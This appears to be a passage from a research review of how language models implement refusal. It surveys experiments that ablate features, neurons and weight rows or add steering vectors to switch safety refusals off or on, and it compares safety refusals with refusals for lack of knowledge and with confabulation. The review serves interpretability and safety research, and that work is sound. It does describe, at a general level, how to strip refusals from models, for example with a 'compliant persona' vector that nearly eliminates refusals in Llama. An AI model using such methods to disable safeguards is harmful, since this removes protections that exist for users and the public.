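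The features were thus necessary for refusal but not sufficient, although steering in the model's middle layers did make it refuse harmless prompts. The features may be insufficient because refusal requires a further signal, such as one that the user wants instructions and isn't just mentioning a crime. Alternatively, the harmless prompts may have been too far from the borderline, whereas Lee, Breck and Arditi deliberately wrote requests close to it. COAI Research's announcement includes no comparison with random features, so it is hard to judge how specific the effect of removal was.

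### Features that become active only after an ablation

Ablating a feature that contributes to refusal may not stop the refusal if other features can take its place. Prakash and colleagues therefore searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features that, when ablated together, would turn a refusal into an answer. They started with features aligned with the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability of the token "I". Ablating the remaining features stopped the refusal for about 70% of 861 harmful prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features stopped no refusals in Llama and 5 in Gemma.

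Prakash and colleagues found that 77 of the 110 selected features in Llama, and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma, were inactive on prompts where they supposedly mattered. Yet leaving these inactive features out of the ablation reduced the number of successes from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that some features stay inactive until an ablation removes others, and then take over.

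A test of necessity can miss a feature that contributes to refusal if removing it activates another feature that compensates. Suppose feature A normally has an activation of 1, feature B has an activation of $\max(0, 1 - A)$, and the refusal signal is their sum. Setting A to 0 raises B to 1, so the signal stays at 1 even though A normally supplies all of it.

| Ablated | A | B | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
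| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with any redundant pair, neither feature seems necessary when a researcher ablates it alone. A search limited to active features would also miss B, because this backup is inactive in a normal run. Self-repair in GPT-2 Small causes a similar problem, but the components responsible for it are already active before the ablation.

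It is less clear that the dormant features in Llama are backup harm detectors. After the ablation, 74% of them became active on template tokens, nearly all of those on the marker that opens the text. Heads copy only from earlier positions, so a given ablation must have the same effect at the opening marker whatever the user asks. A feature that becomes active there can't be responding to the harmful request, though it could still influence refusal indirectly, since many heads attend to that marker. In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens. Raising their activations at the opening marker made the model describe meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher values, refuse to discuss it.

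The labels also don't establish what these features do. Most of the selected features seemed to concern punctuation or programming, and a minority harm or violence. The researchers sorted the Llama features into categories of harm based on the prompts that activated them. When three people categorised a sample using the features' descriptions and example texts, their majority choice matched the researchers' category only 13% of the time.

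A further search found other features that seemed to interact with the original set. In Llama, ablating only these additional features stopped refusal on 330 of 372 prompts. It also switched off 12% of the active features in the original set and reduced the activation of the rest by 81%. The two sets therefore seem to be parts of one chain, and interrupting either part has much the same result. In Gemma, ablating the additional features alone stopped refusal on only 8 prompts.

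### Counting refusal phrases

Researchers can also silence neurons without an autoencoder. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) silenced the 0.1% of MLP activations that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts in eight Llama and Qwen instruct models, which had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Refusals of 100 harmful requests fell by 36% to 98%, and by more than half in six of the eight models. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within one point of the original. In base models, neurons chosen the same way had little effect on refusal.

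These figures come from a program that looks for stock refusal phrases. The researchers also had a language model grade the replies on a stricter rubric, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. These scores rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models, while the phrase counts fell by an average of about 62% and 78%.

The gap means that many replies lost their refusal phrases without giving users what they asked for. For example, a reply to the burglary question could open with "Breaking into a house can be difficult" and continue with vague remarks about locks. It would count as an answer under the phrase counter but score low on the rubric. The silenced neurons in the Llama models may therefore control the usual wording of a refusal more than the decision to withhold information. However, a reply can also score low on the rubric because the model tried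 to comply but answered badly.

Phrase counts can also overstate refusal. When Herring and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 72B through the residual stream at full strength, its output became repetitive nonsense, and the program classified 98% of it as refusals. The baselines are also unstable. Llama 3.2 1B refused 90% of the requests in one set of measurements and 43% in another. Herring and colleagues measured these baselines before changing any neurons, so the difference can't come from the prompts they used to select neurons, which is their explanation for such differences.

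The neurons' location is weak evidence about their role, because the selection method evidently favours late layers whatever the task. In Llama 3.2 1B, 87% of the 200 neurons that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests were in the last three layers, but so were 86.5% of those selected for a task about capital cities and 82.5% of those selected for one about verb agreement. Herring and colleagues report no test of random neurons from the same layers, so it is unclear how much of the drop in refusals is due to the particular neurons they chose.

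### Two selections of neurons with the same effect

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, included that control. They also worked in the opposite direction, trying to make models refuse more by removing parts of them. Their unit is a row of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP block, which produces one number in that matrix's output. For each prompt they calculated the margin

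$$m = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} z_r - \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} z_k$$

where $z$ now stands for a logit, $R$ is a set of tokens that begin refusals and $K$ a set that begins compliant replies. An attribution method then estimated how much each row lowered this margin. The researchers looked for rows that did so on harmful prompts more than on matched harmless ones, penalised rows that matter for ordinary text, and set the top-scoring rows to zero.

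Researchers compared two attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network one layer at a time, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path of inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rows chosen by either method raised refusals of prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while refusals of the matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%. As a comparison for the rows chosen by relevance propagation, the researchers also zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer.

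| Subject of the harmful prompts | Refusals, selected rows zeroed | Refusals, random rows in the same layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within each layer clearly matters, but the change is less selective than the low refusal rate on matched harmless prompts suggests. On a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For medical and legal prompts, the researchers had to zero so many rows that the model's general abilities collapsed.

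Because zeroing a row only removes its contribution, the unmodified model must already have been able to produce these refusals. The rows may have been promoting answers or suppressing refusal. Neither the margin nor Frank's attribution scores can distinguish these two effects.

The two methods chose mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of rows in both lists divided by the number of distinct rows across the two. For the top 1% of rows, the index was 3–6% in all four models they tested, compared with about 0.5% for random selections. Because the lists were the same length, this means about 6–11% of the rows in each also appeared in the other. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant and that each selection is one of many that would work.

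Row counts may understate how much the selections overlap. In all these models, a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, each computed from a row of a different matrix, so setting either row to zero makes the neuron's output zero. If one method picks the first row and the other picks the second, both disable the same neuron, but the Jaccard index counts no overlap. This could matter a good deal, because 78% of the rows that relevance propagation ranked highest in Llama 3.1 8B belonged to these two kinds of matrix. Different neurons can also feed the same later components, as Cheng and colleagues found for their three steering vectors.

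The experiment is therefore good evidence that no single list of rows is the mechanism of refusal, but weak evidence that refusal has several independent mechanisms. As Eswar and colleagues acknowledge, it also didn't test whether the rows are necessary for refusal. Getting the same list twice with one method wouldn't prove much either. When they ranked rows by average activation, the order was almost the same with 8 text samples as with 128. But zeroing the rows that an activation-based ranking picked for hate prompts lowered refusals from 48.8% to 12.4%, when it was meant to raise them.

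### Features near the cutoff

Attribution graphs have a related problem, which Li examined in small Pythia models. When an autoencoder keeps only its 16 highest-scoring features, a tiny change in a score can move a feature across the cutoff. The feature's activation then jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff score, or drops to zero. Across five pairs of autoencoders in neighbouring layers, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder kept in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the set accounted for most of the change in activations.

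A standard attribution graph includes only the features active before the intervention, so it misses any that become active afterwards. It would therefore also miss the dormant features in Llama and Gemma. Li proposes adding the predicted change to each feature's score and selecting features again. For one pair of autoencoders, this reduced the typical error in the predicted activations from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

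However, the corrected graph was worse at predicting how an intervention would affect the model's choice between singular and plural verbs, with an average error of 0.285 logits compared with 0.146 for the standard graph. Li attributes this to the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When a feature suddenly becomes active, that part changes in the opposite direction and cancels much of the jump, so the model's activations change far less than the list of active features suggests.

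This offers another possible explanation for the dormant refusal features. If one of them barely crosses its cutoff after an ablation, the ablation formula subtracts its full contribution, $z_j d_j$, even if the residual stream has hardly changed. Prakash and colleagues began with features whose vectors point along the refusal direction, so subtracting more of them could weaken refusal even if the model never activated a backup. Their autoencoders use a threshold for each feature instead of a fixed number of active features, but activations can jump at a threshold too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring how much the residual stream moves back towards refusal after the first ablation.

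Li's results may not carry over fully to larger models or to refusal. They also depend on the type of autoencoder. In one that keeps every positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, because their activations don't jump when they cross zero.

Li also compared graphs from autoencoders trained with different random seeds. After translating one autoencoder's features into combinations of the other's, Li could reconstruct 85% of a graph using all of the other autoencoder's features, but only 47% using just the features it had selected. Adding the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff made up 73% of that difference. Two lists of active features can therefore look different even when the autoencoders have captured much the same structure. A list of refusal features from one autoencoder is best treated as one possible description of the mechanism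 until researchers have recovered it with another.

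## Comparing safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge

The experiments on heads, neurons and features mostly concerned safety refusals. A model should also decline when it lacks knowledge, for example if a user asks when the basketball player Wilson Brown was born and no such player exists. These knowledge refusals could come from the same mechanism as safety refusals, or the two could have separate causes and share only their wording.

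A lack of knowledge is in one respect harder to detect than harm. Attention heads can copy "break into" from the burglary question to the decision position, but they have nothing to copy when the model lacks a fact. A model could avoid this problem by declining by default and answering only when it recognises what the user is asking about.

### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues found signs of this arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A default circuit promotes declining to answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which inhibit that circuit. This makes a refusal less likely, and the model answers.

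A made-up example shows what would count as evidence for a default. Suppose a model declines whenever its refusal score is above zero. The score could start at 2 and fall by 3 when the model recognises a name, or start at −1 and rise by 3 when the name is unfamiliar.

| Default | Known name | Unknown name | Any name, once a researcher removes the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | −1, answers | 2, declines | 2, declines |
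| Answering | −1, answers | 2, declines | −1, answers |

The two designs behave identically until someone intervenes. The evidence from Claude includes interventions, but only on selected prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes, so we don't know how often Claude relies on this circuit.

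Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied many more names in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each sparse autoencoder feature $j$ they calculated

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

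where $f_j$ is the share of names on whose last token the feature is active. To find general features, they ranked each one by its worst score across the four types of name, so a detector of famous films would not qualify. They did the same with the signs reversed to find features for unknown names. The best features were in the middle layers, from about layer 9 in the smaller model. The top "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

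The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them. Refusals fell only slightly when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature, but fell a lot when they prevented every component from writing along the "unknown" direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

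This fits the second row of the table better than the first, because Gemma answered more often once it lost the signal for unfamiliar names. If declining were the default, the "known" feature should have had the larger effect. Gemma may still have a default signal that the search missed, since the researchers excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. But the experiment mainly shows that Gemma has a signal for unfamiliar names and that this signal affects whether it declines. The steering results are weak evidence of how strong the effect normally is, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream.

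The same features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Two later attention heads that copy facts about a name to the last position attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Steering a known name with the "unknown" feature reduced the heads' attention to it. An unfamiliar name can therefore both promote a refusal and make an answer less available. Anthropic's graphs would not show this effect because they hold attention patterns fixed.

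The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features changed refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that later training probably connected an existing recognition signal to refusal. The signal has less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When they asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma tended towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering shifted its answer only slightly.

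### Familiar names and missing facts

If recognising a name is enough to inhibit a refusal, a model should make things up when it recognises the name but lacks the fact. This seems to happen when Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name is familiar enough to activate the "known entity" features, which can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact, so it is likely to invent a plausible answer. Ferrando and colleagues produced a similar error in Gemma, which declined a question about the made-up Wilson Brown but invented an answer when they strengthened the "known" feature.

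Recognizing an entity also doesn't depend on the stored fact being true. The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that, when asked in Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering the recognition features still works in that case.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, estimated how common such errors are. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago might say he was born there. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 questions, then blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, which was true of 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, associated errors made up 14% of all answers and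 other errors 34%, so about 29% of errors were associated. Among those with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%, so only about 1% of errors were associated.

Training models to decline is also less effective for questions that lead to associated errors. After training, models declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the activations behind associated errors and those behind correct answers. Part of that similarity follows from how they selected the errors, but changing other parts of the computation also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

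Familiarity can't explain every invented answer, however. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four instruct models 3,000 questions about invented names, covering 15 relations such as a landmark's country or a company's chief executive. The models often answered anyway, and how often depended on the relation. For each relation the researchers fitted a map

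$$\hat o = Ws + b$$

from the representation $s$ of a real subject to that of the right answer, $o$. They measured how much closer in direction $\hat o$ was to $o$ than $s$ had been. The better this simple map worked, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

For example, one model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. Lu and colleagues suggest that for such relations a model can compute a plausible answer without knowledge of the subject. The small number of possible countries may also matter, and their controls only partly rule this out. Their instruction to answer with a single short phrase may have discouraged refusals. Still, the results suggest that a model's tendency to decline depends on how easily it can produce an answer, as well as on whether the name is familiar.

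### Answering by default in Qwen3

Kazei (2026) argues in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. Kazei gave the model 784 factual questions and separated its refusals from its confabulations, which are confident wrong answers. Some questions concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data is supposed to end.

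| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure facts before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Events after the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model got 156 of the earlier questions wrong and declined none of them. When it did decline, it nearly always began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A recent date, rather than ignorance itself, therefore seems to trigger refusal.

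These questions don't fully distinguish the two defaults, because many of the obscure ones concern familiar subjects. One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. A model that declines by default might answer because it recognises the Academy Awards. Results on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity, are better evidence. Qwen declined 1.7% of those questions and Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9%, although their accuracy was nearly the same. Kazei thinks Llama declines by default, as Claude seems to, and that the difference comes from training after pretraining.

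Kazei also looked for a feature that marks confabulation, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. One feature was active on every refusal and promoted the opening word "As", but it was also active on 49% of the wrong answers. Kazei found no comparable feature for confabulation. The strongest candidate responded to words about awards. It was active on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, probably because the model handles that topic badly.

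Kazei concludes that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt to answer in which the fact is missing. That is plausible, but it doesn't support one default over the other. In the account based on Claude, the model also makes an ordinary attempt to answer once a familiar name has inhibited the refusal, so it wouldn't need a confabulation feature either. The negative result is also limited to one layer and one autoencoder. Qwen's developers had trained that autoencoder on the base model, and it captured only about half of the variance in the instruct model's activations.

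### Refusal openings without refusals

In a separate experiment, Kazei tested whether activations along a refusal direction determine the whole reply. Kazei obtained three directions for Qwen3-1.7B: one from a probe that distinguishes refusals from wrong answers, one from the "As" feature, and one trained to make refusal openings likely. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart. For each direction, Kazei added a vector about as long as the residual stream on 201 questions that the model had answered wrongly. The first token became a refusal opening in 92% of cases for the probe direction and 100% for the other two.

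Far fewer of the full replies were refusals. Kazei had Qwen itself judge the replies to 30 such questions, and compared the three directions with forcing the first word.

| Change | Replies judged to be refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 |
| Probe direction added | 9 of 30 |
| "As" feature added | 8 of 30 |
| Trained direction added | 9 of 30 |
| First word forced to be "As" | 11 of 30 |
| First word forced to be "No" | 8 of 30 |

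In one case, the unmodified model named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*. After the push, the model began its answer with "As of 2024" and named a different wrong director.

The placement of the vectors helps explain why steering matched forcing a word. Kazei added each vector at the last prompt token after the final layer, where only the conversion into logits remains, so the vector could affect the rest of the reply only by changing the first token. The experiment shows that a refusal opening often doesn't lead to a refusal in this model, but it leaves open whether refusal directions in earlier layers affect more than the opening.

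The location also helps explain how such different directions can work equally well, since each only has to overlap enough with the output vectors for words such as "As" and "There". This case is simpler than that of the refusal cones found for safety refusals, where later layers still process the change.

Kazei made a comparable change in an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B, but without the forced-word control. Adding vectors with norms up to that of the residual stream turned 30–40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–20% for random vectors. A vector with about six times the residual stream's norm raised this to 87%, but one that large may disrupt the model in other ways.

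One experiment steered Qwen away from refusal to test whether it had been refusing questions it could answer correctly. Adding a vector about 0.3 times as long as the residual stream vector left 12 of 30 refusals in place and turned 16 into wrong answers. Random vectors of the same length left at least 29 in place. The direction evidently affects whether the model attempts an answer, but suppressing a refusal doesn't supply the missing fact.

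### Matched prompts for both kinds of refusal

Kazei didn't compare these directions with a safety refusal direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with 213 sets of four prompts. In the example used to guide their construction, all four prompts start with "How can I find the phone number for" and differ only in their endings.

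| | Model should decline | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in the novel *The Lost City* | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named person living in the user's building | The building's management office |

The researchers used six models: the original instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that was trained further, first on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals. They kept a set of four prompts only if all six models declined the two on the left and answered the two on the right.

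At each layer, they computed the mean difference in last-token activations between refused and answerable prompts, separately for knowledge and safety. The cosine similarity between the two directions peaked between a quarter and halfway through the layers. At that peak layer, they trained a probe on one pair of prompt types and tested it on the other pair. Guessing would score 0.50 on this test.

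| Model | Cosine similarity | Safety probe tested on knowledge prompts | Knowledge probe tested on safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B, further trained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, further trained | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, further trained | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

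The similarities are high even for this position, where the activations vary in few ways. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests on similar models, the similarity between random pairs of directions rarely exceeded about 0.5. Son and colleagues found much the same pattern in Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and in Qwen3.5 on another set of 125 matched examples.

They also report that 92–95% of each direction's length lies along the line midway between the two, and describe this common part as dominant. But this percentage is always $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, so it adds no information beyond the cosine. It would be 71% even if the two directions were at right angles.

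The common part may also contain something other than refusal. In the phone number example, both refused prompts ask about a person and both answerable prompts ask about an institution. The instructions for writing the answerable prompts favoured public institutions in both cases, so this difference probably recurs in other sets. A direction for "person rather than institution" would then appear in both comparisons even if the two refusals had nothing else in common. Son and colleagues checked whether shared templates explain their results, and found that the two answerable prompts in a set produce more similar activations than the two refused ones. This doesn't rule out an effect of asking about people rather than institutions, because two questions about institutions should also produce similar activations.

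Son and colleagues infer from the uneven transfer between probes that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the model can answer. A simpler possibility is that the knowledge probe detects famous names. It scored 95–96% on knowledge prompts, which contrast questions about well-known things, such as the Library of Congress, with questions about invented ones. The model presumably knows neither the management office's phone number nor the neighbour's, so such a probe would put both safety prompts on the same side and score near 50%.

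A misplaced threshold could also lower transfer accuracy. Suppose the knowledge probe predicts refusal for scores above 0, and gives harmless safety prompts a score of 1 and an equal number of harmful ones a score of 3. It scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one but labels them all as refusals, so its accuracy is 50%. Son and colleagues report accuracy for these transfers, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the direction is poor or the threshold is misplaced.

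### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues propose that a shared mechanism first triggers refusal, and that the last layers then specify whether the reason is lack of knowledge or safety. Their main evidence for this order comes from a direction specific to knowledge refusals, which they took from the final layer. Along this direction, the values for both kinds of refusal stayed near zero for most of the network, then one rose and the other fell in the last few layers.

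The opposite signs at the end follow from the definition. If $a$ and $b$ are the two refusal directions, scaled to length 1, the parts left after removing the line midway between them are

$$a - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2}, \qquad b - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{b-a}{2}$$

These are exact opposites whatever $a$ and $b$ represent, so only the timing can be informative. A direction from the last layer fits the last layers best, so the researchers repeated the calculation with directions from other layers, and the separation was still concentrated in the late layers. But they projected differences in activation without scaling them to equal length. The residual stream usually grows through the network, so a constant angle between the two refusals would also look like a widening gap.

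The two types already differ well before the final layers. The refusal directions are 37 to 46 degrees apart even at the layer where they are closest, and the knowledge probe transfers poorly from the early layers on. Ferrando and colleagues' recognition features appear around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. A model must also represent something about the name or the harm before it can refuse on that basis. The late layers therefore probably determine how a refusal is worded, after the reason for it has already appeared.

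The shared direction could reflect a shared decision to refuse, or just a tendency to start both kinds of refusal with similar words. At the final layer, it raises the scores of "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes" and "sure". In the further-trained Llama and Qwen models, the attention heads that contribute most to it are in the last fifth of the layers, where they could easily be determining the opening words. In the further-trained Gemma, they are spread over the early and middle layers, which makes a shared decision more plausible.

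Agreement between the directions also peaks in the first half of each network, which is probably too early for it to reflect only wording. To test whether this agreement affects behaviour, the researchers added each refusal direction at the peak layer while the models processed answerable prompts. Both directions increased refusals of both kinds of prompt, strongly in the further-trained Llama and weakly in Gemma. In one example, the knowledge-specific part made the model cite missing information, while the safety-specific part made it cite safety concerns.

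However, the program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately". This is a problem because Kazei found that most of Qwen's refusal openings led to an attempted answer. The overlap also seems only partial, since ablating Joad and colleagues' safety direction left many refusals of incomplete or impossible requests in place.

Before choosing their final models, the researchers trained each original model on only one type of refusal and had GPT-5 judge the replies instead of counting phrases. Training on safety refusals also increased refusals for lack of knowledge, and vice versa.

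| Model | Trivia questions declined, before and after safety training | Harmful requests refused, before and after knowledge training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17% → 32% | 21% → 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% → 40% | 12% → 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% → 42% | 57% → 70% |

We would expect this if both types of refusal came from the same decision, but training that makes a model generally more reluctant to answer would have the same effect. Safety training also reduced the number of trivia questions each model answered correctly, so some of the extra refusals may be due to lost knowledge. The low starting refusal rates for harmful requests are also surprising, since Llama 3 8B refused nearly all the harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' set.

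A more direct test would separate the decision to refuse from the opening words of the reply. Researchers could force every reply to begin with the same neutral words, change the activations along the shared direction in a middle layer, and have a grader check whether the model gives the information. If both kinds of refusal changed together despite the fixed opening, the direction would have to affect more than the first few words.

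## When refusal is settled, from layer to layer and word to word

Fixing the opening words of a response would show whether a model settles on a refusal before it writes them. "Before" can mean at an earlier layer or at an earlier token. Each token passes through every layer, and a refusal may take shape early or late in that pass. The model repeats the pass for every token it writes, so the outcome could be settled at the decision position or stay open for hundreds of words.

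Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, but only at the same layer or higher. A head in layer 20, for example, reads what earlier positions held when they reached layer 20. In a standard transformer, a result that first appears in layer 25 can therefore reach layer 10 at the next position only by changing the word the model writes, which then passes through every layer, starting with the first.

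### From layer to layer

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used each layer's activations to estimate which word the model would produce. On open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge, the probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually between layers 11 and 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and between layers 16 and 35 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. They also found that requiring an answer format can displace refusal, apparently because the model commits to a formatted answer instead.

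*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a more abrupt change in Qwen2.5 7B. In all 17 refusals studied, "sorry" became the top-ranked next word at layer 22 or 23 of 28. The two results are compatible, because even a score that rises steadily passes the others at a single layer. The paper warns that this doesn't locate a causal decision point. The model had also already written "I'm", so it may have been well on the way to refusing.

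Interventions can show how late in the computation the outcome can still change. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a "compliant persona" direction from the difference between the models' activations when instructed to answer fully and when instructed to be evasive. Adding this direction at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful prompts reduced the refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. Zhong and Li then tried to restore the refusals.

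| Further change, with the persona vector added at layer 20 | Refusals, Llama | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
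| Persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona leaves the computation of refusal intact and blocks its expression in late layers. Their main control, removing the vector at layer 20, is weak evidence for this because they remove the vector immediately after adding it. Removing it at layer 18 could not have worked, because the vector had not yet been added.

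The result at layer 22 is stronger evidence. Removing the vector there undid 88% of the loss in Llama, even though two layers had already processed it. Removing it at layer 24 undid only half. Most of the vector's effect on refusal therefore came after layer 22, so whether the model would refuse could still change about two-thirds of the way through the network. The experiment can't show that personas act only in late layers, because a vector added at layer 20 can't affect earlier ones. A persona that a user sets in the prompt could influence every layer.

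The comparison between early and late refusal vectors is harder to interpret. When the researchers added the refusal direction at layer 14 in Llama, a safety classifier flagged 98% of the replies as unsafe, but a language model grading them found almost no harmful information (0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3), so the output was probably broken. With the persona direction removed at layer 22, the early vector also lowered Llama's refusals, from 85.9% of the prompts to 31.9%.

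Some of the refusals restored by late vectors may be refusals in wording only, because Zhong and Li identified refusals by stock phrases. With the refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24, the classifier flagged 53.7% of Llama's replies as unsafe, but at most 24.6% of all replies were flagged and contained no refusal phrase. So at least 29% of all replies were flagged despite containing one.

It is also doubtful that the vector represents a persona. The evasive instructions told the model to withhold information and refuse, so the contrast may mostly capture willingness to answer. The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, but the refusal direction came from harmful and harmless prompts, and a signal for withholding information need not align with it. The researchers also did not remove the persona direction from an unsteered model,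 which would have tested whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

### Along the prompt

The word-to-word process of settling on refusal starts before the reply does. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 40 pairs of prompts that differ in a key word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" They copied Qwen2.5 3B's activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one position and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

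Patching worked even in early layers at the harmful word, but at the tokens just after it, patching had no effect in early layers and was highly effective in the middle ones. The effect weakened further along the prompt, with a partial recovery at the last position, and the most effective layers became deeper from one token to the next. Hu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model constructs the refusal just after the harmful word and then passes it on.

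The movement into deeper layers partly follows from how attention works. The question mark's position has no information about the word "bomb" until an attention head copies it there, and later positions can read that copy only in deeper layers. Information about the word that has no bearing on refusal would probably show a similar pattern. Patching between two harmless words and tracking an ordinary difference in the answers would show how much of the pattern is specific to refusal.

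Some of the failed patches made the model begin with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry", but continue with "happy". The copied activations were enough to produce the first word, but not to sustain the refusal when the model computed the next word from a prompt that still mentioned cake.

### A harm signal during generation

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested whether a refusal needs a harm signal throughout generation. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages that, like GPT-OSS 20B, uses a mixture of experts. The model refuses less reliably in the Indian languages, although its harm direction in layer 11 is much the same in them as in English, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90.

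Researchers first added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass and measured how much the refusal token's log-probability changed at later layers.

| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

An increase of 1.70 makes a token about 5.5 times as likely. Kompella and Mahajan write that the effect decays within about two layers, but in their figures it was almost intact at layer 12 and still visible at layer 14, though it had disappeared by the output.

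When the researchers added the direction again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50–78%) and 4% of harmless requests. A random vector of the same length turned only about 13% of the harmful answers into refusals. They conclude that the model settles on refusal over the course of generation rather than in one pass.

The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the first test measured the probability of one token and the second judged finished replies. Even without steering, the refusal token had a log-probability of about −38, so the model was practically certain to write something else at that point, as a reasoning model would before starting its chain of thought. Steering at that one token might still have changed the reasoning and led to a refusal later. To find out, researchers could add the vector only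 at the first generated token and then judge the complete reply.

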